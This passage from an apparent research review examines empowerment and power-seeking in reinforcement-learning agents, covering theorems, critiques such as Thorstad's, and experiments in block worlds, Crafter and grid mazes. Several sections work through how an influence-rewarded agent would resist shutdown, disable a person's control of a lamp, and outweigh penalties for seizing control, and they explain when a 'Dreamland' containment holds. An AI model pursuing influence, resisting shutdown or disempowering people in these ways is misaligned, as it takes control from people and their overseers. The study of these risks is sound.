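As the agent learns, ζ approaches π\* and the divergence goes to zero, so variational empowerment rises. The paper concludes that an agent also maximises its empowerment as it improves its policy, and that this leads to power-seeking, as does the pursuit of reward.

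A higher left-hand side doesn't necessarily mean more influence. Variational empowerment is a lower bound on a mutual information, and researchers use such bounds when the exact quantity is too hard to compute. Shrinking the divergence brings the bound closer to the mutual information but doesn't change the mutual information itself.

In the lamp example, the bound can rise while the robot's influence stays the same. Suppose the robot presses a working button half the time, and a learned model predicts from the lamp whether the robot pressed. At first the model assigns each answer a probability of one-half, and the bound is 0 bits. Once the model has learned to predict presses from the lamp, the bound is 1 bit, though the mutual information was 1 bit throughout. Now suppose the button is disconnected, and the model initially assigns 90% probability to no press when the lamp is dark. The bound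 starts at −0.74 bits and rises to zero as the model learns that the lamp carries no information about presses, even though the robot has no influence at any point.

To gain influence, the robot would have to do something like move to a working button. That would raise the mutual information itself, but the Self-AIXI objective contains only the divergence, so it doesn't reward the agent for going where its actions have more effect. The divergence term behaves more like a reward for learning, because it stops affecting the agent once the two policies agree.

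Another gap is that Hayashi and Takahashi put policies in their equations where the usual bound has a model that infers which action caused an outcome. A policy instead chooses the next action based on the past, and they give no argument that the two coincide. A further gap is that converging on the best policy can reduce an agent's effective empowerment to zero, if that policy always picks the same action in each state.

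They also describe the drive as both curiosity and empowerment, but the alarm environment shows that the two can require opposite choices. They argue that an agent with an empowerment bonus still ends up with AIXI's reward-maximising policy, partly because designers can reduce the bonus's weight. If so, the bonus has no lasting effect, and the agent eventually seeks only as much power as it needs to maximise its external reward.

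Their broader point doesn't depend on this derivation. They imagine an agent choosing between a region where it has many possible actions and one where it has few, with the same short-term reward in both. An agent that cares only about that reward might be indifferent, while one that also wants empowerment prefers the first region. This is correct if someone puts empowerment into the reward. But the derivation doesn't establish the separate claim that an agent would acquire such a drive simply by learning to act well, and Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments.

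### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate when discussing power-seeking. The first is that power would help agents achieve many goals, the second is that many agents will pursue power, and the third is that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". He accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Arguments for existential risk need the third claim, and he thinks the theorems fall well short of establishing it.

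One of Thorstad's objections is that we learn little about any actual agent by shuffling its goals. An agent might value shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most shuffles of those numbers would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on its own values and shuts down. Thorstad compares this to his choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He could also blackmail or murder her, but having more crimes to choose from doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

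This objection doesn't apply when the agent is rewarded for influence itself, because the designer has specified the goal and nobody has to infer it by counting shuffled reward functions. An agent has zero empowerment once it is shut down, so this reward favours staying on.

The bank-robbery point still applies, because a reward for influence is usually one term among several and a strong enough penalty can outweigh it. But when the reward persists, a one-time penalty must exceed the reward's discounted total. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an extra bit of empowerment on every step is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 in total. A single penalty of 5 for seizing control would therefore not stop the agent, but a penalty of 0.2 on every step that it keeps control would, since the extra bit earns only 0.1 per step.

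Thorstad also doubts that the threat is durable, or hard for engineers to remove. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. Turner and colleagues' theorems imply that most goals would favour going there. Objecting that an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep are alike means giving up the method of counting states, which the argument that agents avoid shutdown depends on.

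Dreamland should work even better for an agent rewarded for empowerment. The agent doesn't need to care about sheep, only to be able to tell the states apart. A Dreamland of 1,000 states gives it log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, at every step, compared with 1 bit in the best room of Turner and colleagues' toy environment. The agent would go in willingly, so this objection is stronger here than against agents with ordinary goals.

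This safeguard works only if Dreamland offers more empowerment, as the agent measures it, than the world outside, and if the exit is really closed. If the agent could still act on the power supply that keeps Dreamland running, it would have a reason to protect that supply.

Thorstad also responds to a separate worry, that designers will specify rewards badly, as in Stuart Russell's story of a machine that gives everyone tumours to test cancer drugs faster. He answers that language models already understand instructions well enough to reject such plans. When he put the tumour plan to GPT-4o, it refused and gave moral reasons. But he grants that rewards could go badly wrong if designers had to turn them into formulas and build them in. Empowerment is such a formula, and it rewards the same things whether or not the agent understands human values. Thorstad's reply is therefore weaker here, though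 it is still a good reason to doubt that anyone needs to build capable agents this way.

His remaining objection, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, while the danger is that an agent will take power away from people. An agent could be very well placed to achieve its goals and use that position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. An agent rewarded for influence would want influence, but other people may or may not lose anything if it succeeds.

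### Influence over things that matter

Empowerment and POWER in its basic form treat all states alike. In 2026 Heitzig and Potham proposed a measure of a person's power that starts from a list of goals the person might have. For each goal g, they estimate the probability C(g) that the person would achieve it if they tried, with less credit for slow success, and combine the results:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

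The exponent ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliable success. It is unrelated to the mixture of policies above. If the goals are k outcomes that the person can bring about with certainty, I equals log₂ k, the same as the empowerment in the table. With two outcomes that get swapped 10% of the time and ζ = 2, I equals log₂(0.81 + 0.81), or 0.70.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* connects this measure to empowerment through *goal revelation*, the amount of information that a person's path carries about which goal they were pursuing. Goal revelation can't exceed the person's empowerment, and it has a lower bound that rises with their capability-based power. A person who can achieve any of many goals must therefore have substantial empowerment. However, substantial empowerment doesn't imply that a person can achieve many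 goals, and the paper gives an extreme example.

An assistant chooses between two ways of setting up a person's controls for three steps. In the first, the person can reach any of four goals, and their empowerment is 3.70 bits. In the second, all the goals are blocked, but the person can flip any of seven switches that don't affect the goals. They have eight choices at each step (flip one of the seven switches or none), so their empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment chooses the second setup.

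Goal revelation can also be misleading. Suppose the controls work 90% of the time, and then someone rewires them so that pursuing either of two goals produces the other's result. The person's path still carries 0.9 bits of information about their goal, but they never get what they want. This assumes the person keeps using the controls as before. A capable agent would learn the new wiring, and neither its POWER nor its empowerment would fall for long.

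The paper also compares the measures in less contrived cases, using 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. Every state had eight actions with random effects on five outcomes, all of which counted as goals. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.75, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 unrelated ones. The correlation between empowerment and the floor set by capability-based power was 0.58, so the two ordered roughly four in five pairs of states the same way. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the single best state in 58% of environments. These environments contained no useless switches or crossed wires, so agreement would probably be lower in a realistic setting.

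An agent rewarded for its own empowerment could be drawn to a switchboard in the same way. Such an agent is less like the usual picture of a power-seeker, since it would prefer 9 bits of control over useless switches to 3.70 bits of control over things people want. POWER has the same weakness if every arrangement of the switches counts as a possible goal, but an analyst can correct this by choosing a distribution of goals that ignores the switches. Empowerment has no goals to adjust, so a designer would have to change what the agent can sense.

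### From keeping options to taking them

Keeping options open often harms no one. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase would permanently remove some possible futures, so optimal policies tend to leave it alone. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents". They write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others.

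A robot can increase its empowerment by taking control away from a person when the person's actions add noise to the channel between the robot's actions and their outcomes. Suppose the robot and the person each have a button that toggles the same lamp, and both decide at the same moment whether to press. If the person presses at random half the time, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off next whatever the robot does, so the robot's empowerment is zero. If the robot unplugs the person's button, its empowerment rises to 1 bit at every step from then on, and the person loses all control of the lamp.

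Changing the details can remove the incentive or reverse it. If the robot can see what the person has chosen before it acts, it already has 1 bit of closed-loop empowerment and gains nothing by unplugging the button. The same is true if the robot and the person have separate lamps. If the person will fetch any of four objects that the robot can't reach, their help can add as much as 2 bits to the robot's empowerment, so the robot loses empowerment by disabling the person. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who similarly argues that disempowering people may reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

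So an agent rewarded for influence has a reason to take control from others under three conditions: their choices interfere with its own, it can stop them, and it gains more than it loses by doing so. None of these conditions follows from the reward alone, and there is little evidence so far on how often they hold in practice. In a preprint cited by the goal-revelation paper, assistants that maximised one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27–56% of computer-generated environments. Although those assistants were acting for someone else, the figures suggest that conflict over influence is common but not inevitable.

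Whether power is a means or the reward itself also affects what a robot and a person might compete to control. Being able to set the lamp would raise the robot's POWER from 0.5 to 0.67, because some goals involve lamps. But a robot whose task is to reach a charging dock still has no reason to touch the person's button, whereas a robot rewarded for empowerment does, even if the lamp is of no use to it or anyone else.

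## Experiments: what empowerment-maximising agents do

An empowerment reward gives an agent a lasting reason to seek influence, but the agent still has to estimate its empowerment and reach places where that empowerment is high. Researchers have tested whether agents can do this in simulation, starting with grids small enough to calculate empowerment exactly.

### Maps of empowerment

In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of every cell in a grid to see which cells an agent should prefer. No agent moved in these experiments. Their box experiment, described earlier, used a five-step horizon, for which an open cell has 5.93 bits. Near a fixed box, empowerment fell to as little as 5.86 bits (58 reachable cells). Near a box that the agent could see and push, it rose to as much as 7.79 bits (221 combinations of the agent's position and the box's). An agent that maximised empowerment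 would therefore avoid the fixed box and approach the movable one.

They also mapped their ten-by-ten maze at four horizons:

| Horizon, steps | Lowest empowerment, bits | Highest empowerment, bits | Difference, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3.70 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 3.46 | 5.52 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 6.41 | 1.91 |

An agent's incentive to move depends on the differences in empowerment between cells. The gap between the best and worst cells is largest at two steps and then shrinks to zero at 100 steps.

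The cells with the highest ten-step empowerment also tend to have the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze. Klyubin and colleagues point out that adding a predator would change the empowerment map but not the map of distances, because an eaten agent has zero empowerment.

In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues applied empowerment to a cart with a pole hinged on top. The controller pushed the cart to increase empowerment locally, and had no instruction to keep the pole upright. The cart experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, described earlier, used a later version of this task.

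### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani studied agents that could alter their world, a three-dimensional grid of earth blocks loosely inspired by *Minecraft*. On each turn an agent chose one of twelve actions: move in one of four directions, take or place a block on one of six sides, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It could carry one block and climb one block at a time.

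With 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps, there were about 15 quadrillion possible sequences, too many to check. For each possible next action, the agent simulated 1,000 random sequences in an exact model of the world and counted the different positions where it ended up. It then took the action with the highest count.

This method can miss rare outcomes. A position reached by one random sequence in 1,000 has only a 63% chance of appearing in the sample. The estimates are therefore somewhat low and vary from turn to turn. The variation was useful, though, because it sometimes moved an agent out of a spot where every available action looked worse than staying.

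In one experiment, agents with three different bodies each spent 1,000 turns in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the bottom five levels. The standard agent dug down and used the blocks to build staircases to the upper levels. Its estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700, and after that it mostly stayed at the top. A flying agent cleared the central column, because earth only got in its way.

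An agent that couldn't climb usually stayed where it was, because it could never have come back up after digging down. Its empowerment estimate already counted the positions below as reachable, so it didn't have to dig for them to be included.

All three agents had an exact model of their world, so a reward for information gain would have been zero from the first turn. The climbing agent still kept building for hundreds of turns, which is fairly direct evidence that an empowerment reward can drive behaviour in a fully known environment.

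Salge and colleagues then added lava, which kills any agent next to it. The only penalty for dying was the loss of empowerment. In one world, a stream of lava separated the agent from a larger area. The agent typically picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed within 50 turns. It compared only the states one action ahead, so it didn't plan the bridge. Picking up the block and placing it each apparently raised its 15-step empowerment.

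In another world, lava spread outward from a corner every five turns. Agents most often made a small island and stood on it, and sometimes did nothing more. Others dug a hole, covered it and made tunnels, which gave them more places to go than the island did. A few stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. All the agents started from the same position, so these differences came from the random sampling. No agent died in about 50 trials.

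Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a large penalty for touching lava would probably also keep an agent alive. But an agent with only that penalty would have no reason to dig tunnels. The survival record also depended on each agent being able to simulate the lava exactly, in a world where nothing happened by chance.

### Learning the rules at the same time

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared novelty, information gain and empowerment in agents that were still learning how their world worked. The world was a grid with walls, lava that ended the episode, and ice on which the agent slipped at random. The agent started in a corner room with a narrow exit between walls and lava, and could turn left, turn right or move forward.

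In the simpler version, the agent kept a table of how often each action had led to each result. Mantiuk and colleagues ran each type of agent five times for 10,000 steps. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states but often slipped off the ice into lava. The agent rewarded for one-step empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death.

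The empowerment agent had little reason to leave, because one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, throughout the safe part of the grid. In any ordinary cell, its three actions have three different results, even when it faces a wall, provided that a blocked move leaves it where it was. The agent also had a reason to stay, because it estimates the empowerment of an unvisited state at zero. Until it has tried an action in a state, its table predicts the same results for all three.

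The more complex version used DreamerV3, a system that learns a representation of the world from images. Over a million steps, the empowerment agent explored its starting room but never got past the exit, though the other agents did.

Mantiuk and colleagues also trained DreamerV3 agents in simpler grids using only intrinsic rewards, then tested them in new layouts using only a task reward. Agents trained on novelty or information gain did better in predictable grids, while those trained on empowerment did better where walls or balls moved at random. During training, the empowerment agents settled into a "comfort zone" near the start or far from walls and lava in the predictable grids, but kept moving in the unpredictable ones because staying still did not preserve their influence there.

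For these experiments, Mantiuk and colleagues report the states discovered, the deaths, and the variety of observations and actions. They show the size of the rewards only in a snapshot of the simpler grid. Plotting each reward as the agents learned could have tested directly whether it fades.

Such a plot would also have been hard to interpret, because some of their definitions differ from the ones for which rewards fade. Their novelty reward is

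−log [visits to this state / visits to all states]

The reward for visiting a state depends on that state's share of all visits, so it need not fall as the total number of visits grows. An agent that divides its time evenly among nine cells receives log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, each time it visits a cell, no matter how often it has visited that cell before.

For the DreamerV3 agents, information gain was the difference between the state an agent predicted and the state it inferred after looking. If an agent already knows that a ball is equally likely to move left or right, each look still gives it 1 bit of information about where the ball is, but it learns nothing new about how the ball behaves. The reward therefore persists wherever there is noise, which may be why the information-gain agent became fixated on randomly moving walls.

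### Estimating empowerment with neural networks

For larger problems, researchers estimate empowerment with neural networks. In 2015 Mohamed and Rezende introduced one such method, VIM. One network takes the starting and final states and predicts the sequence of actions between them. If its predictions are reliable, different action sequences must lead to recognisably different final states, so its accuracy provides a lower bound on empowerment.

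Another approach, LatentGCE (Zhao and colleagues, 2021), learns a compressed representation in which the outcome is a linear function of the actions plus normally distributed noise. The capacity of such a channel has a known formula, so LatentGCE doesn't have to search for the best distribution of actions. The crate formula used earlier, ½ log₂(1 + P/N), is the one-dimensional case.

Ji and colleagues re-implemented LatentGCE and VIM for *Scaling Empowered Agents*. They first tried both on a pendulum, where empowerment is highest when the pendulum points straight up, and on a ball in a walled box, where it is highest when the ball is in the centre. LatentGCE identified these states and VIM did not, which matches what Zhao and colleagues had reported.

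A more general problem is that a method may measure the influence of an agent's current policy instead of the maximum possible influence. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) criticises some earlier methods for this because the current policy's influence can be a very weak lower bound on the maximum. Its method estimates the maximum from recorded data.

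### How SEE works

Ji and colleagues' method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains two policies together. The *skill policy* learns many behaviours whose results are easy to tell apart. The *potential policy* learns to reach states from which the skill policy can carry out many such behaviours.

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The potential policy controls the agent for the first part of an episode, 100 steps in the main experiments. The state it reaches is the *switch state*, s₀.
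2. The program draws a skill z at random, and the skill policy follows it for the rest of the episode.
3. A classifier learns to infer the skill from s₀ and a later state, s₊.
4. The skill policy learns from a reward based on the classifier's score, so it makes its skills easier to identify.
5. The program averages the skill policy's expected reward over eight random skills. The potential policy uses this average as its own reward for being in a state.

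The skill z is a point on a sphere, written as a list of numbers, instead of one of a few labels. The classifier gives each skill the score

f = z · [φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)] / τ

Here φ is a neural network that converts a state into a list of the same length as z, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. The score is high if the agent has moved in the direction of z in φ's coordinates. The classifier is trained to pick the true skill out of a batch of random ones. Ji and colleagues vary the delay between s₀ and s₊ at random so that the agent learns skills with lasting effects.

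The full reward for the skill policy is

r = f − log [average of eᶠ over the true skill and 1,023 random ones]

Suppose instead that there are only four skills, and the true one scores 2 while the others score 0. The classifier gives the true skill a probability of e²/(e² + 3), or 0.71, compared with 0.25 before it receives the outcome. The reward is log₂(0.71/0.25), or 1.51 bits. With 1,024 skills, the reward can be at most log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits.

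This reward leads to a lower bound on empowerment in two steps:

classifier's average reward ≤ influence of the current skills ≤ potential empowerment

Suppose the robot is in the open cell of the large room, where its two-step potential empowerment is 3.70 bits. Its four skills lead to four different cells, so their influence is 2 bits. If the classifier is as uncertain as in the example above, the estimate is 1.51 bits. A better classifier could raise the estimate to 2 bits, and more skills could raise it further, even if the robot stayed in the same cell.

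Ji and colleagues prove that alternately refitting the classifier and improving the skills never reduces the skills' influence from a given switch state. The proof assumes a perfect classifier, and they acknowledge that neural networks don't provide one. They say earlier researchers proved versions of this result.

In practice, SEE phases in the subtracted term by multiplying it by a weight λ, which is 0 for the first 30% of training, rises steadily over the next 50% and is 1 for the final 20%. Without the subtracted term, the reward is not capped at 10 bits, and the agent can increase it by moving further in φ's coordinates. This encourages exploration, but the reward is no longer a lower bound on empowerment.

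Switching between policies within an episode also matters. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies in separate episodes, the skills always started from the same area. The potential policy then did not consistently find the places where empowerment was highest, presumably because the agent had little experience using its skills there.

### What the SEE agents did

Ji and colleagues tested SEE in four settings and chose the classifier's input variables for each. An agent could gain empowerment only by influencing those variables.

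| Setting | Variables that counted | Where the potential policy went | What the skills did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 measurements of a simulated ant and a ball | The centre of the arena | Walked outward in different directions |
| AntSoccer | The ball's position | To the ball | Kicked it in different directions |
| BuilderBench | The positions of three cubes | Behind the cubes, close to them | Knocked them in different directions |
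| Craftax-Classic | The contents of the agent's inventory | Wherever it could gather materials and make tools | Built, mined and made more tools |

Changing the relevant variables was enough to send the ant to the ball instead of the centre. The VIM and LatentGCE agents did much worse. They barely moved in Ant, and they did not consistently approach the ball or stay near the cubes. When the LatentGCE agent did reach the ball, it sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where the agent could do less with it. Neither method had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues had to reconstruct them, which may explain some of the failures.

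The largest test used Craftax-Classic, a fast version of *Crafter*, a game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights zombies and skeletons. Each observation contains 1,345 numbers, and the agent chooses from 17 actions. The game tracks 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and building a furnace, but the agent received no reward for them. After a billion steps, SEE agents unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic method.

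In one episode, the potential policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Ji and colleagues then ran different skills from the same point. Between them, the skills made a pickaxe, planted a tree, collected stone, built a furnace, slept and defeated an enemy. The empowerment estimate also rose as the agent acquired materials during the potential policy's part of an episode. This fits the prediction that an agent rewarded for influence will gather resources even without a task that needs them.

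The agents also enclosed themselves with plants and crafting tables, especially early in training. Ji and colleagues describe these structures as houses that the agent built at night to defend against enemies. However, the skill policy's reward depended on the inventory, which changes when the agent puts down a table or a plant. Placing objects can therefore make skills easier to identify, and some of the building may be a by-product of this. Comparing how often agents built with and without enemies nearby would help separate the two explanations.

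SEE agents learned to avoid or kill zombies and skeletons, although health was not one of the variables used to measure their empowerment. A dead agent can't change its inventory, so staying alive preserved its empowerment. Ji and colleagues report, without giving figures, that an agent rewarded with 1 for every step it survived learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting. A survival reward also persists in a familiar world, so persistence alone doesn't explain the SEE agents' crafting.

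### How much of the behaviour came from empowerment

The achievement scores are averages over five training runs, each tested in 128 new worlds. The illustrations of tool use, building and survival are weaker evidence, since each comes from a single run. Ji and colleagues also show structures from the other four runs, but these come from selected episodes, so they don't show how common building was.

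The comparison with 5.5 achievements also has weaknesses. Ji and colleagues took that figure from another paper instead of running the method themselves. To train its classifier in Craftax-Classic, SEE also copies the game at switch states and tries new skills from there. The official count leaves out these extra steps, so a billion counted steps involve about 1.9 billion simulated ones.

The agents that earned the most achievements did not have the most faithful empowerment reward. With λ fixed at 0, agents unlocked more than 9 achievements, but their reward no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. With λ fixed at 1, which keeps that bound throughout, they unlocked far fewer. In the standard version, λ had reached only 0.4 after a billion steps. Another version also scored highly on achievements even though its empowerment estimates collapsed. The extra push to explore therefore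 probably explains a good part of the 7 to 8 achievements.

In the continuous settings, some agents had the opposite problem, with high empowerment estimates but little useful behaviour. When Ji and colleagues replaced the classifier's formula with a more flexible one, the ant's empowerment estimates rose, but it explored less and ended further from the centre. In AntSoccer, the same change produced skills that barely moved the ball. The ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre tiles during training, compared with 539 under the standard method. A classifier trained strictly on outcomes from each switch state caused a similar problem in Ant, because it could identify skills from tiny movements.

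Ji and colleagues reduced this problem by adding noise to the states during classifier training, which made very small movements hard to detect. They also excluded irrelevant variables. In Craftax-Classic, they left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent empowered over its health would value skills that lower its health. These choices make the behaviour more sensible, but they also mean that the agents sought influence only over a few variables that the designers had picked. The Craftax-Classic results don't show what an agent would do if its reward covered everything it could observe.

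### Whether the reward faded during training

Ji and colleagues come close to directly testing whether empowerment fades as agents become familiar with an environment, because they plot the empowerment estimate during training. The estimate rose consistently in Craftax-Classic and gradually in the continuous settings. The Craftax-Classic curve is less relevant because agents play in newly generated worlds, so they become familiar with the rules of the game but not with a particular place.

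The ant's arena, by contrast, has the same layout throughout. The agent's skills covered all or nearly all of the 576 tiles early in training, and the empowerment estimate kept rising afterwards. If the 500 million training steps were spread evenly, the agent would have visited each tile about 870,000 times, and a count bonus of 1/√N per tile would have fallen to about 0.001.

A rising estimate doesn't prove that empowerment was rising. The classifier and the skills were both improving, and λ was changing, so the estimate could have risen even if the agent had stayed in one place. Errors can also make estimates fall. VIM's values were unstable and very large at the start of training, so a later drop wouldn't show that the agent was losing empowerment as it became familiar with the arena.

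The ant's results are therefore consistent with the theory that empowerment does not fade, but they are not a clean test of it. A better test would train an agent until its model and skills stopped improving, leave it in the same environment, and record its empowerment, novelty and information gain. The block world provides stronger evidence on one point, since its agents had complete knowledge from the start and still acted on differences in empowerment. But Salge and colleagues did not measure how novelty or information gain would have changed in that world.

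### Other agents

These experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent that maximises its own empowerment will take options away from others. The SEE agents killed zombies and skeletons, but these are scripted enemies whose options Ji and colleagues did not measure. The moving balls in Mantiuk and colleagues' grids were only obstacles.

The block world comes closer, because at each turn Salge and colleagues estimated how much empowerment an agent with a different body would have had in the same position. The world that the flying agent cleared suited the other two bodies poorly. While the climbing agent was building, the flying body's estimated empowerment varied widely, because the climbing agent took no account of it. A second climbing agent, however, could have used the staircase straight away. Whether the changes would have helped or harmed another agent therefore depended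 on what that agent could do, but no second agent was present to cooperate or interfere.

Salge and colleagues also describe earlier simulations with several agents. In one, agents that could sense how many others were nearby formed clusters, because they needed neighbours to produce different sensor readings. In other work, agents could increase their overall empowerment by coordinating, while unpredictable agents acted as noise and reduced the empowerment of those interacting with them. An agent could respond by moving away, which would not necessarily reduce other agents' options.

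Belikov suggests that unpredictable companions could even be useful. An agent might become fixated on a switch with many settings, as some people become hooked on computer games, and other agents could break the fixation by making the switch harder to control. But if the other agents behave regularly or submissively, the agent's empowerment can stay high, and each agent might settle into keeping one toy.

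Belikov argues this but does not test it. The argument implies that an agent could gain empowerment by making others more submissive, as well as by disabling them. To test this, researchers would need to let an agent maximise its own empowerment in a world where it could restrict a second agent, and measure both agents' options. The bystander experiments measured a bystander's loss of options only when an assistant was maximising someone else's empowerment.

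## Observation: empowerment in people and in language model agents

The trained agents described so far sought empowerment because researchers had put it in their reward. Nobody can set a person's reward, so psychologists have to infer from people's choices whether they seek influence for its own sake. Language model agents raise a similar problem, because measuring how much influence an agent has doesn't show whether anything in its training rewarded influence.

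### A game of combining elements

In the online game *Little Alchemy 2*, players start with earth, fire, water and air and combine two elements at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example, but most combinations make nothing. Players keep each new element they make, and the full collection has 720. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from 29,493 players, who tried about 4.7 million combinations over three weeks.

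They defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements players can make from it. Players can make 83 others from "human" and one from "alien". This measure is a count of what a single combination can produce, not a channel capacity in bits.

New players don't know what the combinations will produce, but they can guess from the meanings of the words. To imitate this, Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks on part of the game's combinations and had them predict the rest. The value of a combination is its chance of success multiplied by the average empowerment of its likely products. Suppose clay and life have a 50% chance of making something, which would be "human" 80% of the time and "alien" 20% of the time. With empowerments of 83 for "human" and 1 for "alien", the value is 0.5 × (0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 1), or 33.3.

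The main rival explanation was that players try elements they have rarely used. An element's score is then √(log T/(t + 1)), where T is the number of trials so far and t is how often the player has used the element. On the hundredth trial, with natural logarithms, an unused element scores 2.15 and one used 24 times scores 0.43. Two other possible explanations were that players reuse recent elements and that they simply look for combinations that will work.

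Brändle and colleagues compared each combination that a player chose with a random one that the player could have chosen instead. A positive coefficient means that players tended to choose the combination with more empowerment:

| Comparison | Coefficient for empowerment |
|---|---|
| Online game, allowing for seldom-used elements | 0.38 |
| The same, also allowing for recently used elements | 0.40 |
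| Online game, both combinations succeed or both fail | 0.08 |
| Paid version with ordinary names and pictures | 0.30 |
| Paid version with nonsense names and scrambled pictures | −0.05 |

Other things being equal, when two combinations differ by one unit on the regression's scale, players pick the better one about 59% of the time if the coefficient is 0.38 and about 52% if it is 0.08. With millions of choices, even an effect this small is statistically significant, so its size is more informative than its significance.

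The drop to 0.08 suggests that much of the apparent preference for empowerment is a preference for combinations that work. A failed combination makes nothing and so has no empowerment, so the two preferences usually favor the same combinations. However, the 0.38 and 0.08 aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses the networks' predictions and the second uses the game's true combinations. In another analysis, which controlled for the predicted chance of success, the coefficient was 0.12. A modest preference for empowerment therefore seems to remain.

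The coefficient was 0.22 for seldom-used elements and 1.76 for recently used ones. The larger coefficient is partly due to the game's design, which leaves elements in the work area after a failed attempt.

The two paid versions tested whether players rely on general knowledge. Both used the same combinations, but in one, Brändle and colleagues replaced the names with words such as "Fold" and "Vode" and scrambled the pictures. The preference for empowerment disappeared among the 98 people who played that version but remained among the 97 who played with ordinary names. We would expect this if people seek empowerment as they estimate it, since a player can't guess what a Vode might lead to.

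But we would also expect it if people want empowerment only as a means. Participants in the paid versions earned 10 cents for every new element, so an element that led to 83 others would be worth up to $8.30 to someone who cared only about money. The original game paid nothing, but a player who wanted to complete the collection would still have a reason to make "human" early. In simulations, a player guided by the game's true empowerment values built a larger collection than people did, so seeking empowerment is a good strategy for collecting elements, whatever the player's motive.

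Players were also more likely to continue playing after making elements with high empowerment. This fits a desire for options, but a player with more elements left to find also has more reason to continue. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that other strategies, such as players setting their own goals within the game, might explain the same data.

The study can't show whether the preference lasts once the game is familiar. Some players got to know the game well (563 tried more than 1,000 combinations, and nine found every element), but the analysis left out repeated combinations, so every choice in it was new to the player. Someone who has found all 720 elements can still use "human" to make the same 83 things, but the study doesn't test whether anyone would want to.

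### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares people with trained agents in a more open-ended game. In the study, 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 spent up to 20 minutes playing a modified version of *Crafter*, the game in which Ji and colleagues' agents made tools. The players learned what the buttons did but were not told what to achieve.

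Lidayan and colleagues also trained several kinds of agents, 13 of each. One kind earned a reward for reaching the edge of familiar territory and another for visiting varied states. A third earned a task reward for unlocking achievements and staying healthy.

For each player, Lidayan and colleagues calculated the variety of states visited, information gained and empowerment. They estimated one-step empowerment in each state from what had happened when the player acted there, then added up the estimates for all states. A state consisted of the object in front of the player, the contents of the inventory and any recent improvement in health, food, water or energy.

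People with higher achievement scores tended to have more varied states and more empowerment, but scores had no consistent link with information gain. Lidayan and colleagues show these relationships in scatter plots and don't state the coefficients in the text. Over time, information gain fell, the variety of states rose quickly and then levelled off, and empowerment rose steadily.

The information-gain curve shows an average per action, while the empowerment curve shows a running total, so their different shapes don't confirm that rewards for knowledge fade while rewards for control last. Under the information-gain formula, the first use of an action in a state gains 1 bit, the tenth gains 0.14 and the hundredth 0.014, so the average falls as players repeat themselves. The empowerment total would rise from 20 bits to 40 and then 60 if a player twice found 20 more states worth 1 bit each.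 Its rise shows that players were finding more places where their actions had known effects, but it doesn't show that control continued to motivate them.

The estimate also rises when a player merely tries an action. It starts at zero in a state where the player has done nothing, as in Mantiuk and colleagues' simpler grid. If there are 100 possible states, trying one action once raises it to 0.96 bits, because that action's known result is easy to tell apart from the random result assumed for untried actions. The measure therefore depends partly on how many states a player has tried anything in.

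This may also explain some of the correlation with achievement. A player who makes a pickaxe adds an item to the inventory and so enters a new state, which increases the achievement score, the variety of states and possibly the total empowerment at once.

The agents' results give a clearer reason not to infer a motive from measured empowerment. Agents trained on the task reward, which did not include empowerment, had more of it than the children and about as much as agents rewarded for reaching new territory. They gained it because tools and materials helped them unlock achievements, and the same could be true of people who set themselves similar goals.

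The children's speech offers some support for this explanation. Lidayan and colleagues recorded what players said to themselves and used a language model to identify remarks that expressed goals, such as needing meat. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, the proportion of such remarks correlated at 0.8 with the average achievement score. The sample was small and the analysis exploratory, and children who were doing well may have found it easier to think of goals.

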